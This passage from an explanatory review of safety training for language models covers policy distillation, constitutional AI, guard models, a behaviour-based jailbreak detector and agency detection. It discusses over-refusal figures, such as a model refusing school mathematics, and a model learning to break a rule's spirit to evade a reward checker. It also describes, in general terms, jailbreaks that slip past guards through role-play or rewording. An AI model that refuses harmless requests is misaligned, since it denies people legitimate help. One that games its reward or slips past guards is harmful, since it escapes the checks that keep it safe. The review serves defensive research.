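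Removing the policy makes the trained model recall the rule itself. A developer could include the whole policy with every request, but this is slow, and the model can still overlook the relevant rule. In the 2024 version, the strong model learned from its own examples. Developers have since used the method to pass such reasoning on to other models.

The method could weaken the influence of surface cues for the same reason that training on reasons without apologies does. But a model could still pick the rule because of an alarming word and then write a convincing argument for it.

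According to *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), the original method reduced both successful jailbreaks and false refusals. Later versions have not always avoided false refusals. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) criticises current training for giving as much weight to reciting the rules as to analysing the request. It also mentions an attempt to reduce false refusals by mixing mathematics problems into the refusal data. That remedy makes sense given that Xue and colleagues' model began refusing school mathematics after training.

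*PolicyAlign* (2026) uses policy-conditioned self-distillation, which trains a model to respond without the policy as it would if given the policy, so the model doesn't have to imitate answers written by someone else. Across three base models, this method improved results on every safety test and preserved general ability. The trained model complied with 88.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, while other training methods mostly reduced compliance.

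The model still doesn't fully help with about one in nine harmless requests, on a test where leading commercial models now refuse under 3%. The result also doesn't show how the model would respond to reworded harmful requests. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* traces unsafe behaviour after policy training to the base model, which suggests the new reasoning doesn't fully replace what the model had learned before.

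The policy itself can be wrong or incomplete, as was the definition of hate speech that made one of Wang and Song's classifiers worse at catching hate against immigrants. In 2023, OpenAI described using GPT-4 to find such problems in draft guidelines. The model labelled content according to the draft, and policy writers examined the cases where its labels differed from human ones.

### Training on principles

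A policy has to anticipate the kinds of request it covers. Principles are more general, so they could in theory guide a model in cases that no policy writer considered. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model criticises and then revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. The revised answers become training data, so people don't have to write an ideal answer to every harmful request.

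*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* distinguishes this from methods that put rules into the reward. For GPT-4, OpenAI used a separate model that checked answers against rules and penalised violations during reinforcement learning. The penalty applies only to violations the checker recognises, so the model may learn to give answers that break the spirit of a rule without being penalised. Including principles in the training data doesn't remove this risk if the model is later trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on surface cues.

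Developers combine this method with other safety training, so it is hard to tell how much the principles themselves contribute. A fair test would train two models on the same requests, one with the principles and one without, and measure both errors on unfamiliar requests. Kim and Kim found that general reasons reduced false refusals less than specific ones, which is a reason for caution because principles are also general.

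### Guard models trained on variants

Training a guard on many generated variants of an attack, as Peng and colleagues did, makes it less dependent on the exact wording. The guard can also learn to treat a new cue, such as role-play, as a sign of harm if every training example with that cue is harmful.

Ming and colleagues' system addresses this by generating harmless variants too. For a new disguise, language models derive rules for rewriting text in that style and apply them to both harmful and harmless requests. For a new kind of harm, such as help with gambling, the harmless examples are legitimate requests on the same subject, such as asking for advice on avoiding risk. They write that unrelated harmless requests "would let the guardrail pass by topic alone". Xue and colleagues' matched harmless data follow the same principle.

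The table shows both errors for the two threats that Ming and colleagues examined most closely. The original guard had opposite problems with them.

| Threat | Missed harm, original guard | Missed harm, patched | False alarms, original guard | False alarms, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 57.4% | 1.1% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Role-play | 2.6% | 2.3% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The guard already caught nearly all harmful role-play, but only by also blocking two thirds of harmless role-play. A developer who measured only attack success would have seen almost nothing to fix.

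The same study shows why training on failures alone is a poor patch. When the researchers trained the guard only on examples it had got wrong or was unsure about, false alarms on role-play fell to 3.1%, but missed harm rose from 2.6% to at least 10%. (The results give 89.37% as both the share of harm caught and the F1 score, which is inconsistent with the other rows. If the F1 score is correct, the guard missed about 18%.) Most of the guard's mistakes had been false alarms, so the training set consisted mainly of harmless requests and made the guard too lenient. Including some examples that the guard already handled well prevented this overcorrection.

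These rounds do not seem to have taught the guard to recognise harm in general. Its F1 score on XSTest rose only from 79.7 to 82.7 over all six patches. The guard learned to separate harm from role-play and gambling, but it became only slightly better at separating harm from alarming words.

The format of the guard's output may be part of the reason. Each training example includes a justification as well as a verdict, and the justification can influence what the guard learns. But the guard outputs its verdict first, so the justification it writes for a new request can't affect that verdict.

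### Judging by behaviour instead of appearance

Piet and colleagues built a second detector that tests what a request does. Most jailbreaks in their collection work with any harmful question, so the detector separates the suspected jailbreak from its original question and combines it with other questions known to be harmful. If a language model then gives harmful answers, the text is a jailbreak, however unusual or ordinary it looks.

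With false alarms at 1%, this detector missed 4.1% of jailbreaks that had produced harmful output, compared with 0.2% for the detector retrained every week on all jailbreaks. However, it caught some new, computer-generated attacks that the weekly detector missed. Because it has to generate and check several answers for each suspicious request, Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts to new threats.

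The same idea could help an agent recognise whom it might harm. Ants, the agents in the river game and the tag models all identified others by a colour, a scent or a number. In *Artificial Empathy* (August 2026), Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan proposed that an AI system could instead identify other agents by how they behave. They call this agency detection, the ability to tell purposeful behaviour from other activity.

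Their system starts from an agent that has already learned a task of its own. It watches something move and tries to predict what will happen next on the assumption that an agent like itself is choosing the actions:

predicted next state = Σ P(action) × predicted result of that action

The sum covers every action the supposed agent could take, and the probabilities depend on what the agent seems to value. The system adjusts its estimates of those values to fit what it observes. If the system can then predict the movement well, the movement probably comes from an agent, and the estimates also show what the agent is trying to do. An apple falling off a table should be much harder to explain as a series of choices.

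Kuhn and colleagues tested this on a 15-by-15 grid. The system, whose own agent had learned to collect food, watched another agent that had learned to reach the lower-left edge, alongside a decoy that moved at random. The system then had to play the edge game itself. Across five runs, it did far better than random movement after 35 episodes and nearly matched the trained agent it had watched. The researchers conclude that it must have learned to distinguish that agent from the decoy, since copying the decoy would not have helped.

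This is indirect evidence from a very small test. Random movement is about the easiest decoy to reject. A robot vacuum cleaner or a river that always flows downhill would be harder, because their movements are predictable and can look purposeful. Kuhn and colleagues list other limits: the system could see the whole grid, the test had only one real agent to detect, and they chose a starting agent with a similar structure. They didn't change the other agent's appearance, so they didn't test the idea's main advantage.

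Kuhn and colleagues also did not build a restraint. Their present system only infers the aims of the agents it finds, though they hope a later version will combine those aims with its own. Behaviour is also a cue, so a restraint that depended on agency alone could miss harm to a sleeping person, who shows little purposeful behaviour, and could restrain action needlessly around a toy robot. An adversary could also build a decoy that behaves like an agent, though this should take more work than copying a colour.

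### Changing the cue, then the harm

All these repairs can be tested in the same way. The tester first changes the cue and keeps the harm the same, for example by asking for the same harmful help in different words. The tester then does the reverse and changes the harm while keeping the cue, as when a harmless request uses the same alarming word. This gives two measures:

- effect of the cue = refusal rate with the cue − refusal rate without it, for requests that are equally harmful
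- effect of the harm = refusal rate for harmful requests − refusal rate for harmless ones, with the same cue in both

A good repair brings the first close to zero and the second close to 100 percentage points. Both are necessary, because a chatbot that refuses either everything or nothing also has a cue effect of zero.

Sangfor's patches do well on the second measure. Within role-play, the original guard blocked 97.4% of harmful requests and 66.9% of harmless ones, a difference of 30.5 points. After the patch, the difference was 96 points. For gambling, it rose from about 25 points to 97. The main results don't include the first measure, which would require testing the same harmful requests with and without the role-play.

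Karne's repair of Qwen3Guard made the guard depend much less on blunt wording, but the guard also began to flag more of the safe requests in XSTest, which contain alarming words that the repair was not meant to affect. A developer therefore has to test cues that the repair did not target. If people have a reason to defeat the restraint, the developer also has to let testers keep changing the cue after each refusal, because a fixed set of rewordings measures only the gaps that somebody has already found.
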